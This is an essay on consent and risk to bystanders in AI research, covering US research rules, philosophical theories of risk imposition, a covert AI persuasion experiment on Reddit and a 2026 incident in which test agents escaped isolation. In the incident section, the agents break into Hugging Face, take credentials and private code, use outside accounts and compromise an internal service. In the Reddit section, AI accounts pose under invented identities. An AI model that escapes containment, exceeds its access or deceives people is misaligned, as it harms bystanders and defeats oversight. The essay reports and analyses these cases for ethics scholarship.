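# Consent and community authorisation for AI research that puts third parties at risk

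## What research ethics requires, and whom its rules leave out

Research ethics is the set of principles and rules for what researchers may do to other people to find something out. It developed around medicine, and its central requirement is that people consent before anyone experiments on them. This requirement suits AI research poorly because much of the risk can fall on people who aren't being studied. For example, a company might test whether a new model can break into computers, intending it to attack only dummy machines. If the engineers have left an internet connection open, the model could break into the servers of a hospital supplier that knows nothing about the test.

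Nobody at the firm signed anything or had a chance to refuse. The firm, its staff and the patients whose records it keeps are third parties, or bystanders, because the research puts them at risk although they are not researchers, participants or customers. The company imposed a risk on them, meaning that it raised their chance of harm, when it started the test, not when the model found the open connection. If the model had found nothing, the firm would have been lucky, but the company would still have put the firm's servers at risk. A research subject, by contrast, is someone whom the research studies or acts upon in order to learn something. The rules on consent protect research subjects in some detail but hardly mention bystanders.

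### What informed consent does

Consent makes permissible an act that would otherwise wrong a person. A surgeon who operates on a patient without it, for example, commits an assault. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* treats consent as a "legitimacy requirement". Without it, a substantial intervention in a competent adult's body or private sphere is impermissible, even if the intervention would help her, her physicians recommend it, other people would gain from it and she had agreed to it before changing her mind. This requirement holds only "absent severe jeopardy for third parties". The standard account therefore treats bystanders as people whose danger may override a patient's refusal, but gives them no power to refuse.

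For consent to count, the researcher must first disclose what the study is for, what will happen, what might go wrong and what the alternatives are. Lawyers have measured the required detail by what professionals customarily mention, by what a reasonable person would want to know, or by what the particular patient, with her own values, would want to know. The US research rules use the reasonable-person standard. Disclosure achieves little without understanding, though, and many participants in medical trials overestimate how much they will benefit or fail to grasp that they may receive a placebo. Where a side effect is unknown only because the science is young, bioethicists generally still accept the consent as valid. By the same reasoning, AI developers, who often cannot list in advance what a new model will do, could still ask for consent if they admitted that they cannot.

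The person must also be competent to make the decision. If she is not, a proxy decides for her, or doctors follow a directive she wrote earlier. Her decision must be voluntary, which it is not if she agrees under a threat to make her worse off. Philosophers disagree about whether offers can also make consent involuntary. A poor patient who can get a life-saving drug only by joining a risky trial has no decent alternative, but the same is true of a rich patient whose only cure is unpleasant, and few would call the rich patient's consent void. She must also be free to refuse and, if she agrees, to leave later. It may even be impossible to waive the right to leave.

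In the hospital supplier's case, the company could have met the first of these conditions by publishing a notice of its test, and a careful reader at the supplier might even have understood it. But the notice would not have asked for the supplier's consent. The supplier could not have declined the test, or withdrawn from it without unplugging its servers.

Whether researchers need consent from bystanders as well as subjects depends on why they need it from subjects, and there is no agreement on that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out seven rationales for requiring consent and raises difficulties for each. If consent exists to protect people from investigators who care too much about their results, bystanders need it as much as subjects do. The same is true if it exists to prevent anyone from living under another's arbitrary control. A rationale based on the special standing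 of a person's body gives less reason to seek bystanders' consent, since a test of hacking skill involves no physical contact with them.

Researchers and officials also don't always need consent from the people they directly affect. US review boards may waive it for some minimal-risk research. Doctors test emergency treatments on patients they have no time to ask, and governments change traffic rules, which alters accident rates on a large scale, without consulting each driver. A defender of AI testing could cite the traffic case with some force, but a traffic authority is accountable, at least indirectly, to the people on the road, while the company in the example is accountable to its shareholders.

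### Nuremberg, Belmont and Helsinki

In 1947, the judges who tried Nazi doctors for experiments on prisoners wrote the Nuremberg Code, which states that "the voluntary consent of the human subject is absolutely essential". The Code makes no exception for emergencies or trivial risks. It also requires that subjects know and comprehend enough to reach an "understanding and enlightened decision". Later rules have kept this requirement of understanding but relaxed the absolute requirement of consent.

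The United States based its own rules on the Belmont Report. A national commission created by the National Research Act of 1974 wrote it after nearly four years of monthly discussions and, according to HHS's *The Belmont Report* (the US health department's page on the document), four days of intensive deliberation in 1976. The Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (1979) released it for public comment that April.

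The Belmont Report rests on three principles. Respect for persons requires researchers to treat people as autonomous and to protect those whose autonomy is diminished. The duty to obtain consent follows from this principle. Beneficence requires researchers to do no harm, maximise possible benefits and minimise possible harms. Justice concerns who ought to receive the benefits of research and who ought to bear its burdens. *Human Participants in AI Research* (McKee, 2023) adapts all three to AI and adds a fourth, accountability, because technology companies have far more money, legal help and knowledge than the people they study.

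By themselves, the principles of beneficence and justice would cover bystanders. If a test wrecks a firm's servers, the firm bears a burden of the research and may get none of the benefit. But the commission's task was limited to research "involving human subjects", and the regulators who turned its principles into rules kept that limit.

The World Medical Association, which speaks for physicians internationally, ratified the latest revision of the Declaration of Helsinki, its principles for medical research, on 19 October 2024. Practical Neurology's *Updated World Medical Association Declaration of Helsinki for Medical Research Ethics Released* (2024) reports that the new text treats informed consent as an ongoing process and has stronger language on community engagement. Engagement means informing and consulting a community, and researchers can do that thoroughly and still go ahead over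 the community's objections. Stronger language on engagement therefore does not amount to requiring community authorisation, a much larger demand under which the community's decision binds the researchers.

### Whom the US rules protect

The Common Rule, a policy that many US federal departments share, gives the Belmont principles legal force. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021), an institutional review board must approve a study before it begins, unless the study falls into an exempt category. The board must have at least five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone with no tie to the institution. Members with a conflicting interest may not take part in the review. The board can approve a study, require changes or reject it, and the institution's officials cannot overrule a rejection. It reviews riskier studies again at least once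 a year, and it can halt a study that has caused subjects unexpected serious harm.

These powers are considerable, but the board holds them for the sake of human subjects. The rule defines a human subject as "a living individual about whom an investigator" doing research obtains information, either by intervening or interacting with the individual or by using private information or biological samples that identify them. The information must be about the individual. In the break-in, the investigators want to learn about the model and nothing about the supplier, so the supplier's staff are not subjects. The firm itself could not be one, since it is not a living individual.

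The definition does cover some people who don't know they are in a study. It counts any manipulation of a person's surroundings for research purposes as an intervention. If a team secretly had a model argue with users of an internet forum and recorded whether they changed their minds, those users would be human subjects. On paper, then, someone whom researchers secretly experiment on is better protected than someone whom their test affects by accident.

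A second exclusion limits which risks the board may consider. The board weighs the risks to subjects against any benefits to them and the importance of the knowledge that the study may yield, but it "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" as risks within its responsibility. The rule's example is an effect on public policy, which suggests a respectable motive, since a few people at a university should not be able to block a study of prison sentences because they dislike the laws that might follow. But for a study that teaches a model to find flaws in software, the same rule excludes most of what could go wrong from the board's review.

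The rules also treat benefits more broadly than risks. The board may count the importance of the knowledge in a study's favour, but it may not count the later uses of that knowledge against it. Similarly, on consent forms, researchers must describe the foreseeable risks "to the subject" but the expected benefits "to the subject or to others".

The rules mention risks to people other than subjects only once, where they require boards to have procedures for promptly reporting unanticipated problems that involve "risks to subjects or others". A risk to bystanders can therefore be reported after something has gone wrong, but the criteria for approval do not require anyone to ask about bystanders beforehand. Some fields of medicine and biology have their own rules or guidance on risks to bystanders.

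All of this applies only where the Common Rule does, and the rule does not cover most AI research inside companies. It covers research that a federal department or agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates, and only where the agency has taken steps to apply it. In practice, the rule is largely a condition of public funding, and a developer that pays for its own experiments has not accepted that condition, whoever its subjects are. The developer could come under the rule by taking a federal grant for a project. It could also set up a review board voluntarily, but the board would have only the powers the company gave it. Newer rules have not clearly closed this gap. In June 2026, *Protection of Human Subjects* in the eCFR, the government's continuously updated online edition of federal regulations, still had the same sections under the same headings.

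AI research is inconsistent in reporting ethics review and consent, even for people who are plainly its subjects. McKee used a language model to identify papers from two large AI conferences, NeurIPS and AAAI, between 2021 and 2023 that involved collecting new data from people. Roughly 9 per cent did. Of these, 25.8 per cent reported an independent ethics review and 17.5 per cent reported consent. At NeurIPS, 43.8 per cent of such papers reported consent, compared with 2.6 per cent at AAAI. Some researchers may have obtained consent without mentioning it, and the language model may have misread some papers, so the figures are an imperfect measure of how often researchers obtained consent. Still, they make it hard to argue that AI research has a settled practice of consent that could simply be extended to bystanders.

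### Research, publication and release

Computer security researchers have gone further than the federal rule. *Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research* (Cranor, Hazelwood and colleagues, 2024) quotes the call for papers of the computer security conference USENIX Security. The organisers require authors to consider harm to people and to "other entities, like companies", whether it occurs during the research, on publication or later. They may reject a paper whose authors have not done this, however good the science. They also warn that a review board's approval is not enough, because they do not expect such boards to understand security research well. Under this standard, researchers would have to consider harm to the hospital supplier. But the organisers control only their own programme, so a company that keeps its results private or posts them on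 a preprint archive does not have to meet the standard.

The call for papers separates harm done during a study from harm done by its results, and for AI it helps to divide the results further into publication and release. Research is systematic investigation, including the testing of a model, and the people who run it can stop it. Publication makes findings or methods known to others. Release lets other people use the system itself. A company that offers a model as a hosted service keeps it on computers it controls, and can watch for misuse, restrict access or shut the service down. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the trained parameters, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Anyone with a copy can then run or alter the model, and no one can recall it, so the people it puts at risk cannot withdraw the way a participant in a drug trial can.

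Publication and release are hardest to justify when they spread a dual-use capability, meaning knowledge or a system that can be used for both beneficial and seriously harmful purposes. A model that finds flaws in software helps the supplier's engineers fix their servers, but it also helps a thief break into them. Here the harm depends on the choice of someone the developer does not control and may never hear of. The thief also picks the victims, so it is hard even to say whose consent the developer would need.

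Existing guidance gives only hints about what to do then. Cranor and colleagues hold that computing research which intervenes in people's lives should not go ahead without informed consent, but concede that this may be difficult in some cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers studies of anonymised health records, where the main danger is a data breach, a risk few patients could assess. It favours legal and technical safeguards for these studies, with a democratic decision about whatever risk remains. Someone might propose the same for AI. Others might let the affected community decide, pay people for the risk, or argue that those people would have agreed if asked. Each of these proposals substitutes something else for individual consent, which raises the question of what, if anything, can stand in for the agreement of the people whom AI research and releases put at risk.

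## How AI research and releases expose people who did not agree

AI research and releases affect people without their consent in three ways. Researchers may use people as subjects without telling them. A test may go wrong and harm people who were not part of it. Someone outside the project may use published results or a released model to harm people of their choosing. These cases differ in what the exposed people could have refused beforehand and in what anyone can do for them afterwards.

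### Unwitting subjects

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI-powered accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with nearly four million users, without telling anyone there. People post an opinion on the forum and invite others to argue them out of it. Posters who change their minds award the successful reply a "delta", so the researchers could use deltas to measure persuasion. Their unsigned draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes replies to 1,061 posts.

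The researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three treatments. In the first, a language model received only the post. In the second, another model first read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed the person's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, so that the reply could play on them. In the third, the researchers used a model they had trained on replies that had won deltas. They then dropped posts that users had deleted, which left 478. The personalised replies won a delta 18 per cent of the time, the generic ones 17 per cent and those from the specially trained model 9 per cent, compared with 3 per cent for human replies. The one-point gap between personalised and generic replies means little in a sample of this size, so the profiling, the most intrusive part of the experiment, made no clear difference.

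The users had agreed to something fairly close to this. They had asked strangers to change their minds, and they presumably knew that strangers on Reddit may lie about themselves. But the forum's rules ban undisclosed AI, and the users had not invited researchers to profile them. The CMV Mod Team's notice to users, *META* (2025), lists AI accounts that posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers' instructions to the profiling model, as quoted in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, falsely stated that the users had "provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data".

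According to the draft, the university's ethics committee approved the study, but a university spokesperson told 404 Media that the committee had called it "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The researchers could not have complied with the rules without abandoning the study they had designed. They were free to ignore the advice because the committee only makes recommendations, whereas a review board under the US rules can reject a study outright. The moderators also say that the researchers first proposed arguments based on values and later switched to personalised ones without going back to the committee.

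In their defence, the researchers argued that people who know about an experiment behave differently, and that a real manipulator would not ask permission. Ho (2025) reports in *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* that they also described their 10 to 15 comments a day as negligible on a forum that receives about 7,000. A member of the team had read every comment before it was posted. The moderators replied that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had studied the same subject using a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without experimenting on anyone. Still, the researchers had a point about what their method added, because a downloaded discussion can't show whether a living reader changes her mind.

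Their argument is a better reason for not asking each poster than for not asking the moderators, who could have kept the secret. Samia Hurst, a bioethicist at the University of Geneva, makes roughly this distinction in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025). She would let researchers go without individual consent if the study carried only everyday risks, no other method could answer the question, the knowledge was worth having, and the researchers told people promptly afterwards and let them withdraw their data. She would also have required the moderators' authorisation, as one would ask a school before studying its pupils. She thinks the study was probably no longer low-risk once the AI posed as a trauma therapist, though she concedes that she might not have foreseen that as a committee member. Ethics committees face this difficulty whenever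 a model writes the messages, because they approve a plan before anyone knows what the subjects will read.

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025, after it had ended, according to *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), a later analysis of the AI accounts' comments. The moderators complained to the university, waited for its answer and informed the forum's users on 26 April. They said they would have refused permission, but one of them told Retraction Watch that they gladly help researchers who approach them first (*Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, 2025).

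The university gave the principal investigator a formal warning and promised stricter review, including coordination with online communities before experiments begin. But it would not oppose publication, because it considered the insights important and the risks, such as trauma, "minimal". Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, disagreed about the risks and called the study one of the worst breaches of research ethics she had seen. Within days of the moderators' notice, the researchers decided not to publish. They also apologised, and Reddit banned the accounts and announced legal demands. Most of these measures were directed at the researchers. Users mainly received information, as the moderators left the comments up for a time so that people could check whether a machine had argued with them.

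The experiment may also have harmed users who never talked with the AI accounts. Sara Gilbert, who directs research at a Cornell University laboratory on online communities, asked whether people would still trust that they were talking to other people, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they did not. Getting consent from each poster would not have protected these bystanders.

### Tests that go wrong

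Something close to the imagined break-in at a hospital supplier happened to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit flaws in software. It had switched off safeguards that its customers' versions have, to measure the models' full capability, and it relied on isolation to contain the tests. The isolation failed, and between 11 and 13 July, agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into Hugging Face's systems looking for solutions to their test problems. They obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's incident technical report of August 2026.

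Hugging Face was the main victim but not the only one. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents also took control of an application that belonged to a customer of Modal, another cloud company. In the updates to its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) adds that the agents used four accounts on four other services, and a few more during other evaluations. Hugging Face also advised its users, in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), to replace their access tokens and check their accounts for recent activity, while it was still working out whether the intruder had reached any customer data.

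None of the people harmed by the incident had agreed to take part in a test of OpenAI's models. They had no contract with the company, so they had no terms of service to read or reject. OpenAI's customers do have a contract, and the incident did not affect their data or the products they use.

Hugging Face's security team detected the intrusion before OpenAI did and disclosed it on 16 July, without knowing which model had driven it or who was running it. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own systems on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face the next day, informed the company and went public on 21 July. Hugging Face therefore learned who was behind the break-in about a week after it ended. On 28 July, OpenAI was still notifying the owners of other services its agents had used.

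OpenAI did not intend any of this, but it had earlier warnings. In late May, an internal team saw agents reach the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation and advised that the run did not need to be stopped. Agents then overloaded an internal service until it failed on 4 July. OpenAI found that the agents had compromised the service. The company made repairs and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July, but agents got out again the next day. The leaders who handled the response had not understood that agents in supposedly separate tests were communicating with each other. OpenAI now accepts that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have prompted it to act sooner.

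If a company imposes a risk when it starts a test, the decision to resume testing on 7 July deserves at least as much scrutiny as the break-in that followed. There is a serious case for such tests. A developer that never measures what its models can do at full strength can't know which safeguards they need before release, and those safeguards protect companies like Hugging Face, among others. But this is a much stronger reason to run the tests at some point than to run them again within days of a compromise that the company did not yet fully understand.

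As redress, OpenAI worked with Hugging Face on the investigation and admitted it to a programme that lets security teams use OpenAI's models for defence. None of the five steps OpenAI announced on 21 July was a payment to anyone. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thanked OpenAI for its collaboration, but thanks given afterwards are poor evidence that his company would have agreed beforehand, and he could not speak for the strangers whose accounts the agents had used. Hugging Face had also reported the intrusion to the police before it knew whose agents were responsible.

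The outside inquiry was short, and OpenAI limited its scope. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, spent a total of six days at OpenAI's premises, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. This period includes the break-in but not the warnings of May and June, for which outsiders must rely mainly on OpenAI's own account.

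METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. Investigators would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Such an inquiry could explain why the agents behaved as they did, but investigators of model behaviour have no particular authority to decide what OpenAI owes the companies and account holders the agents reached.

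### Harm through other people's use of the results

Misuse can harm people even when the research goes exactly as planned. A developer creates a system or discovers a method and makes it available. Someone else obtains it, decides to use it against other people and harms them. The developer controls only the creation and release, but without its decision to publish or release, the later steps might never have happened or might have been much harder for the wrongdoer.

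The Zurich experiment could start such a chain. The draft describes how the researchers ran their accounts and how often the replies persuaded people. In it, the researchers warn that malicious actors could use the same abilities to sway public opinion or interfere in elections. Someone who wants to do that would learn from the draft that the approach works. The decision not to publish reduced this danger only slightly, because the draft had already circulated. When the researchers closed public access to it, Retraction Watch linked to a copy it had downloaded. The comments also remained available for the 2026 analysis of how the accounts used invented identities and appeals to authority. Both uses were legitimate, but the researchers could not restrict the material to legitimate users.

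The moderators had raised a related objection, that publication would encourage other researchers to experiment on online communities without consent. In its reply, as the moderators quote it, the university weighed the value of the insights against risks such as trauma. It gave no weight to the members of other forums on whom later teams might experiment, and those people would have been hard to identify.

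Misuse generally harms people whom the developer could not have identified in advance. Suppose a developer releases a model that can imitate a person's voice. Two years later, a fraudster buys a stolen list of bank customers and telephones the elderly ones in their grandchildren's voices. When the developer released the model, the list did not exist, some of the victims had not opened their accounts and the fraudster may not have thought of the scheme. The developer could perhaps have estimated how many people would lose money, but not which ones, so it could not have asked for their consent. Fraud with deepfakes (AI-generated imitations of real people) already hurts people daily, according to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026).

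The victims of misuse may also never learn which release contributed to their loss. In its first disclosure, Hugging Face could not say whether its attacker had used a commercial model or an open-weight one. It found out because OpenAI had records of its own tests and came forward. If a thief had run an open-weight model on his own computer, no developer would have had such records. A victim in that position can't complain to the developer or sue it, and can recover anything only if the police catch the thief and he still has the money.

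The same incident also complicates the case against release. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, the models' safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker and blocked its requests. The company then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, to reconstruct the events in hours instead of days. People who never agreed to a release may therefore also benefit from it, often without knowing about either the benefit or the risk.

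Saeri and colleagues ran a Delphi study of how experts think vulnerability to AI risks and responsibility for addressing them are distributed. In a Delphi study, participants answer a survey in several rounds, see one another's anonymous ratings and reasons, and may revise their own. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries took part, and 214 completed all three rounds. They assessed 24 kinds of AI risk over a five-year horizon. For each risk, they also rated seven groups from 1 to 5 on how vulnerable the group is and, separately, on how responsible it is for addressing the risk.

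The experts gave users of AI and "affected stakeholders" (members of the public, consumers and employees subject to AI decisions) median vulnerability ratings of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk, but mostly rated affected stakeholders 2 or 3 for responsibility. They gave developers of general-purpose AI, governments, regulators and standards bodies 4 or 5 for responsibility. They also considered the developers moderately to highly vulnerable, but to lawsuits, regulation and reputational damage rather than to the direct harms that fall on the public.

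This mismatch is not objectionable in itself. Passengers are the people most vulnerable to a plane crash, but nobody thinks they should inspect the engines. Saeri and colleagues make the same comparison, but point out that in aviation and similar industries, mandatory standards, enforcement and liability bridge the gap between those who bear the risk and those who control it. In AI, they argue, comparable mechanisms are only beginning to appear or do not exist. A developer that slows down to make its system safer bears the whole competitive disadvantage, while most of the benefit goes to other people.

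The experts also thought the stakes were high. On average, they gave a 21 per cent chance that people would use AI for weapons or cyberattacks with catastrophic results within five years if nobody took further precautions, and 12 per cent if companies and governments took cost-effective ones. Catastrophic here means, for example, more than a million deaths or more than 100 billion dollars in losses. These numbers are best taken as a measure of concern, because the panellists were specialists in AI risk, and specialists tend to give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than forecasters with a good record do. Some of the panellists had volunteered, and four-fifths came from Europe or North America. The ratings of responsibility are also limited, because Saeri and colleagues asked who should address each risk, not who should have the power to refuse it.

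### What the routes change

The Zurich researchers had the username of each poster they were experimenting on and, for some, a guess at age and politics, and they could have written to the moderators at any time during the study. OpenAI had no list of the people its tests might harm, but according to its technical report, agents had already used other people's credentials on Hugging Face in May, during unrelated training. Someone who had looked for this in the logs could have identified Hugging Face as a likely target and warned it or asked its permission, though the customer of Modal would have been much harder to predict. When the risk comes from misuse, a developer can at best identify a population, such as people with bank accounts.

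Whether or not it is worse to use people than to endanger them, intention affects whether researchers can protect them without giving up what they want to learn. The Zurich team said it had to deceive its subjects because the experiment would have failed if they had known. OpenAI's evaluation did not need Hugging Face's servers, so better isolation would have protected Hugging Face and left the measurement intact. A developer that releases a dual-use capability has less room to reduce the risk to bystanders without giving up its aim.

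The routes also differ in how long someone can still stop them. The Zurich team could have stopped its experiment at any time, but the people with a reason to demand this learned of the experiment only after it had ended. By the time OpenAI began to shut down the evaluation on 19 July, its agents had copied some private data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. No one can recall an open-weight release, so a person who learns of the danger afterwards and objects has no one who can act on the objection by withdrawing the model.

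## Whether exposing someone to a risk without consent wrongs them

If OpenAI's agents had escaped from their test in July 2026, found nothing of interest and stopped, Hugging Face would have lost nothing. Whether OpenAI would still have wronged Hugging Face depends on what rights people have against one another. If they have only a right not to be harmed, a developer whose risky test harms no one owes bystanders nothing. If they also have a right not to be put at risk, OpenAI arguably needed permission before it started the test.

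The argument that imposing a risk requires consent has three steps. First, people have a right not to be harmed without their consent. Second, that right implies a right not to be exposed to a risk of that harm. Third, only the person who holds a right can waive it, so anyone who wants to impose a risk must first get consent from everyone exposed.

Few people dispute that there is a right against harm, provided that "harm" doesn't cover everything that leaves someone worse off. A baker who wins a rival's customers with better bread doesn't violate the rival's rights. Martin Smith's *Probability, Normalcy and the Right against Risk Imposition* limits "harm" to physical injury and death. AI research would require adding the theft of data and money, but this is a small extension, because theft also violates rights. Most of the disagreement is about whether the right against harm extends to being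 put at risk of harm.

### An empty chamber

Suppose a man puts one bullet into a revolver, spins the cylinder, points the gun at a sleeping woman and pulls the trigger. The chamber is empty, and she never learns what happened. Smith uses a case like this to show why many philosophers believe in a right against risk. No amount of pleasure the man takes in the game could justify it. Anyone who saw him could use force to stop him, and a court could punish him afterwards. These are usually signs that someone's rights are at stake, and since the woman came to no harm, the obvious candidate is a right against the risk itself.

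One can resist this conclusion by holding that people have a right only against harm that materialises. On this view, the man acted viciously but wronged nobody. Others could still use force to stop him, because they could not know that the chamber was empty and he might have been about to kill. The state might also punish him to deter others. But whether he violated the woman's rights would depend on the position of a bullet he could not see, so he could not know, when deciding whether to pull the trigger, whether her rights forbade it. If rights are supposed to govern what people do to one another, people should be able to tell what those rights forbid before they act.

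Smith notes that some philosophers count the risk itself as a harm, because it sets back a person's interests or reduces her autonomy even if nothing happens. On this view, a separate right against risk would be unnecessary. It would still be unclear which risks people may impose, because even the small risk from a neighbour's toaster would harm her slightly.

It also matters whether risk means objective chance or likelihood given the available evidence. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) recalls the first nuclear test, in July 1945. Some of the physicists had wondered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them examined the problem and thought this very unlikely, but they still called further work "highly desirable" in their report. Physicists now know that ignition was impossible, so the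 test exposed humanity to no risk in the objective sense. Smith prefers to measure risk by the available evidence, and by that standard the physicists did risk everyone's life. His measure suits AI better, because under the objective one a developer that released an untested model could claim, if no harm followed, that there had never been a risk.

### The problem of paralysis

If every risk required consent, however, almost no action would be permissible. Making toast could start a fire that kills a neighbour, though Smith puts the chance in the order of one in billions. Drivers and builders impose larger risks on strangers every day. Häggström points out that even crossing a street has some chance of setting off a global catastrophe, since wrong turns and chance meetings in Sarajevo in 1914 led to the First World War. Asking for consent would not help much, because a single refusal could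 stop someone from driving.

If people have a right not to be put at risk without their consent, almost any action could violate it, because almost any action puts someone at some risk. Philosophers call this the problem of paralysis. Holm (2016), in *A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, concludes that the problem seems fatal to such a right unless someone can say how much risk violates it.

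One could respond by giving up such rights and weighing total harm against total benefit. But then, according to Encyclopedia.com's *Risk Ethics*, a large enough gain to one person can always justify a loss to another. It would also make no moral difference whether someone took a risk for his own benefit or imposed the same risk on somebody else. That is hard to accept, because a man who plays Russian roulette on himself is foolish but doesn't impose the danger on another person, as the man in the bedroom did.

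### Drawing a line

The most natural repair is that the right protects people only against risks above a certain size. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, a defence of a minimal state based on individual rights, Robert Nozick (1974) asks how small a probability of harm is enough to violate a right, and finds no principled answer.

A single cut-off for probability would treat a chance of a bruise like an equal chance of death. Nozick therefore considers multiplying the probability of a harm by its severity and forbidding any act whose product reaches a fixed value. That value could be the smallest harm that violates a right when the harm is certain, but the natural-rights tradition sets no such minimum, since it holds that stealing even a penny violates a right. Even a threshold of one penny would be too low to be useful. If a life is worth ten million dollars, a one-in-a-billion chance of death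 is worth one cent, so the rule would again forbid using a toaster.

A threshold also permits some acts that it should not. Suppose the threshold is a one-in-500,000 chance of death. The man now puts his bullet into one of 100,000 six-chamber revolvers, picks a gun at random, spins the cylinder and fires at the woman. Her risk of death is one in 600,000, which is below the threshold, but it is still wrong for him to do this.

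Thresholds also give poor results when a risk is spread over many people. In an example that Smith takes from the philosopher David McCarthy, a man wants to get rid of a toxic chemical. If he dumps it in a pond that he shares with a neighbour, the neighbour runs a one-in-a-thousand risk of poisoning. If he dumps it in a river, a million people downstream each run a one-in-a-million risk. If the threshold lies between these two figures, he violates his neighbour's right when he uses the pond but violates nobody's right when he uses the river. Yet if the risks are independent, the chance that he poisons at least one person downstream is about 63 per cent (Smith gives 64). A developer that releases a model useful to fraudsters is like the man who uses the river, because each bank customer faces little risk but somebody will very probably lose money.

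Nozick suspected that it was a mistake to draw the line at some level of probability, since every point except zero and one seems arbitrary. He thought a better theory might use some other consideration, but he knew of none that worked. Smith has since proposed using how much explanation the harm would need. If the sleeping woman died, nobody would ask how it could have happened, because the bullet had to be in some chamber and this one was as normal a place for it as any other, however many revolvers there were. If the neighbour died because someone made toast, people would want to know about the wiring, the gas supply and why nobody raised the alarm. Smith holds that people have a right against acts whose normal outcomes, in this sense, include their injury, even if that injury is improbable.

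This gives a plausible result for OpenAI's tests. The first escape called for an explanation, but after the warnings of the following weeks another escape needed much less explanation, so restarting the evaluations on 7 July was closer to roulette than starting them had been. The test works less well for misuse. Each fraud has its own explanation, such as a stolen list and a trusting victim, just as each car crash has its own cause. If that makes every fraud abnormal, a release that will almost certainly lead to fraud counts as low-risk. Smith allows that people may also have a right against probable harm, but such a right would bring back the threshold and the problem of the man at the river.

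In *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint*, Madeleine Hayenhjelm looks instead at whether anyone could repair the harm. Among other things, she holds that it is wrong to impose a risk of reparable harm that exceeds what one could realistically repair. On this view, a company might be allowed to put access tokens at risk, because their owners can replace them, but not private medical records, which nobody can make private again once they are public. The distinction is useful for AI, but it can't replace a judgement about probability, because cars and toasters can both cause death, which is irreparable, but cars are much more likely to do so.

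### Rights that can be outweighed

McCarthy gives up thresholds. As Smith describes his view, every imposition of risk, however small, infringes a right, but a good enough reason can make the infringement permissible. For example, someone who suddenly falls ill may take a life-saving drug from another person's large stock if there is no time to ask, even though this infringes the owner's right. Judith Jarvis Thomson, on whose work McCarthy draws, called an infringement a violation only if it lacked sufficient justification. Their approach gives the right result in the river case, because a million people have a complaint, whereas with a threshold none did.

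McCarthy's view handles the toast case less well. If the neighbour has a right that nobody make toast next door, and a mild preference for toast over bread outweighs it, the right must be weak. Critics call this the cheapening of rights. McCarthy must also explain why the game with 100,000 revolvers remains forbidden when making toast is allowed, since with enough revolvers the game is safer than making toast. Following Thomson, he answers that the gunman intends to impose a risk, while the person making toast only foresees imposing one.

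Smith has a good reply. Suppose the gunman doesn't care about the risk and fires only because his toaster is broken and someone has offered him a slice of toast for doing it. His conduct is hardly any better. Conversely, a spiteful man might run his toaster solely to put his neighbour in danger. He has an ugly character, but nobody may knock him out to stop him. If Smith is right, a developer can't defend a test merely by saying that it never meant to endanger anyone.

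Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, defends a rights-based approach that also counts the rights of the person who imposes the risk. This makes it easier for a rights-based view to explain why someone may make toast despite the small fire risk to a neighbour, because the neighbour's claim is weighed against the person's freedom to run a household, which matters more than one slice of toast. A company that wants to test a powerful model can appeal to a freedom to do research, but hardly to the freedom to lead an ordinary life.

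The OpenAI staff who advised against stopping the evaluation in June may have had good reasons, but they were weighing other people's rights against their employer's project without involving those people.

### Risk as a fair exchange

Nozick says a society could forbid a risky act, allow it if the person compensates those actually harmed, or allow it if the person compensates everyone exposed. Compensating everyone exposed might be fairest, but it would take an enormous amount of administration. He therefore considers a proposal by the legal philosopher Charles Fried, in which each person allows others to impose normal risks of death on him and gains the right to impose such risks on them. Nozick objects that a child who dies from one of these risks never enjoys a comparable benefit, and that it is little comfort that the adults ran the same risks when they were children.

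The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson turns a similar idea into a condition for imposing risk. He holds that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk, but that others may override it if the exposure is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Hansson requires the exposed person to gain, whereas under McCarthy's view a large benefit to other people might be enough. A pedestrian must put up with traffic if deliveries, buses and ambulances make her better off in a society with cars than in one without. The sleeping woman gains nothing from a practice of shooting at sleepers, even if the guns rarely fire.

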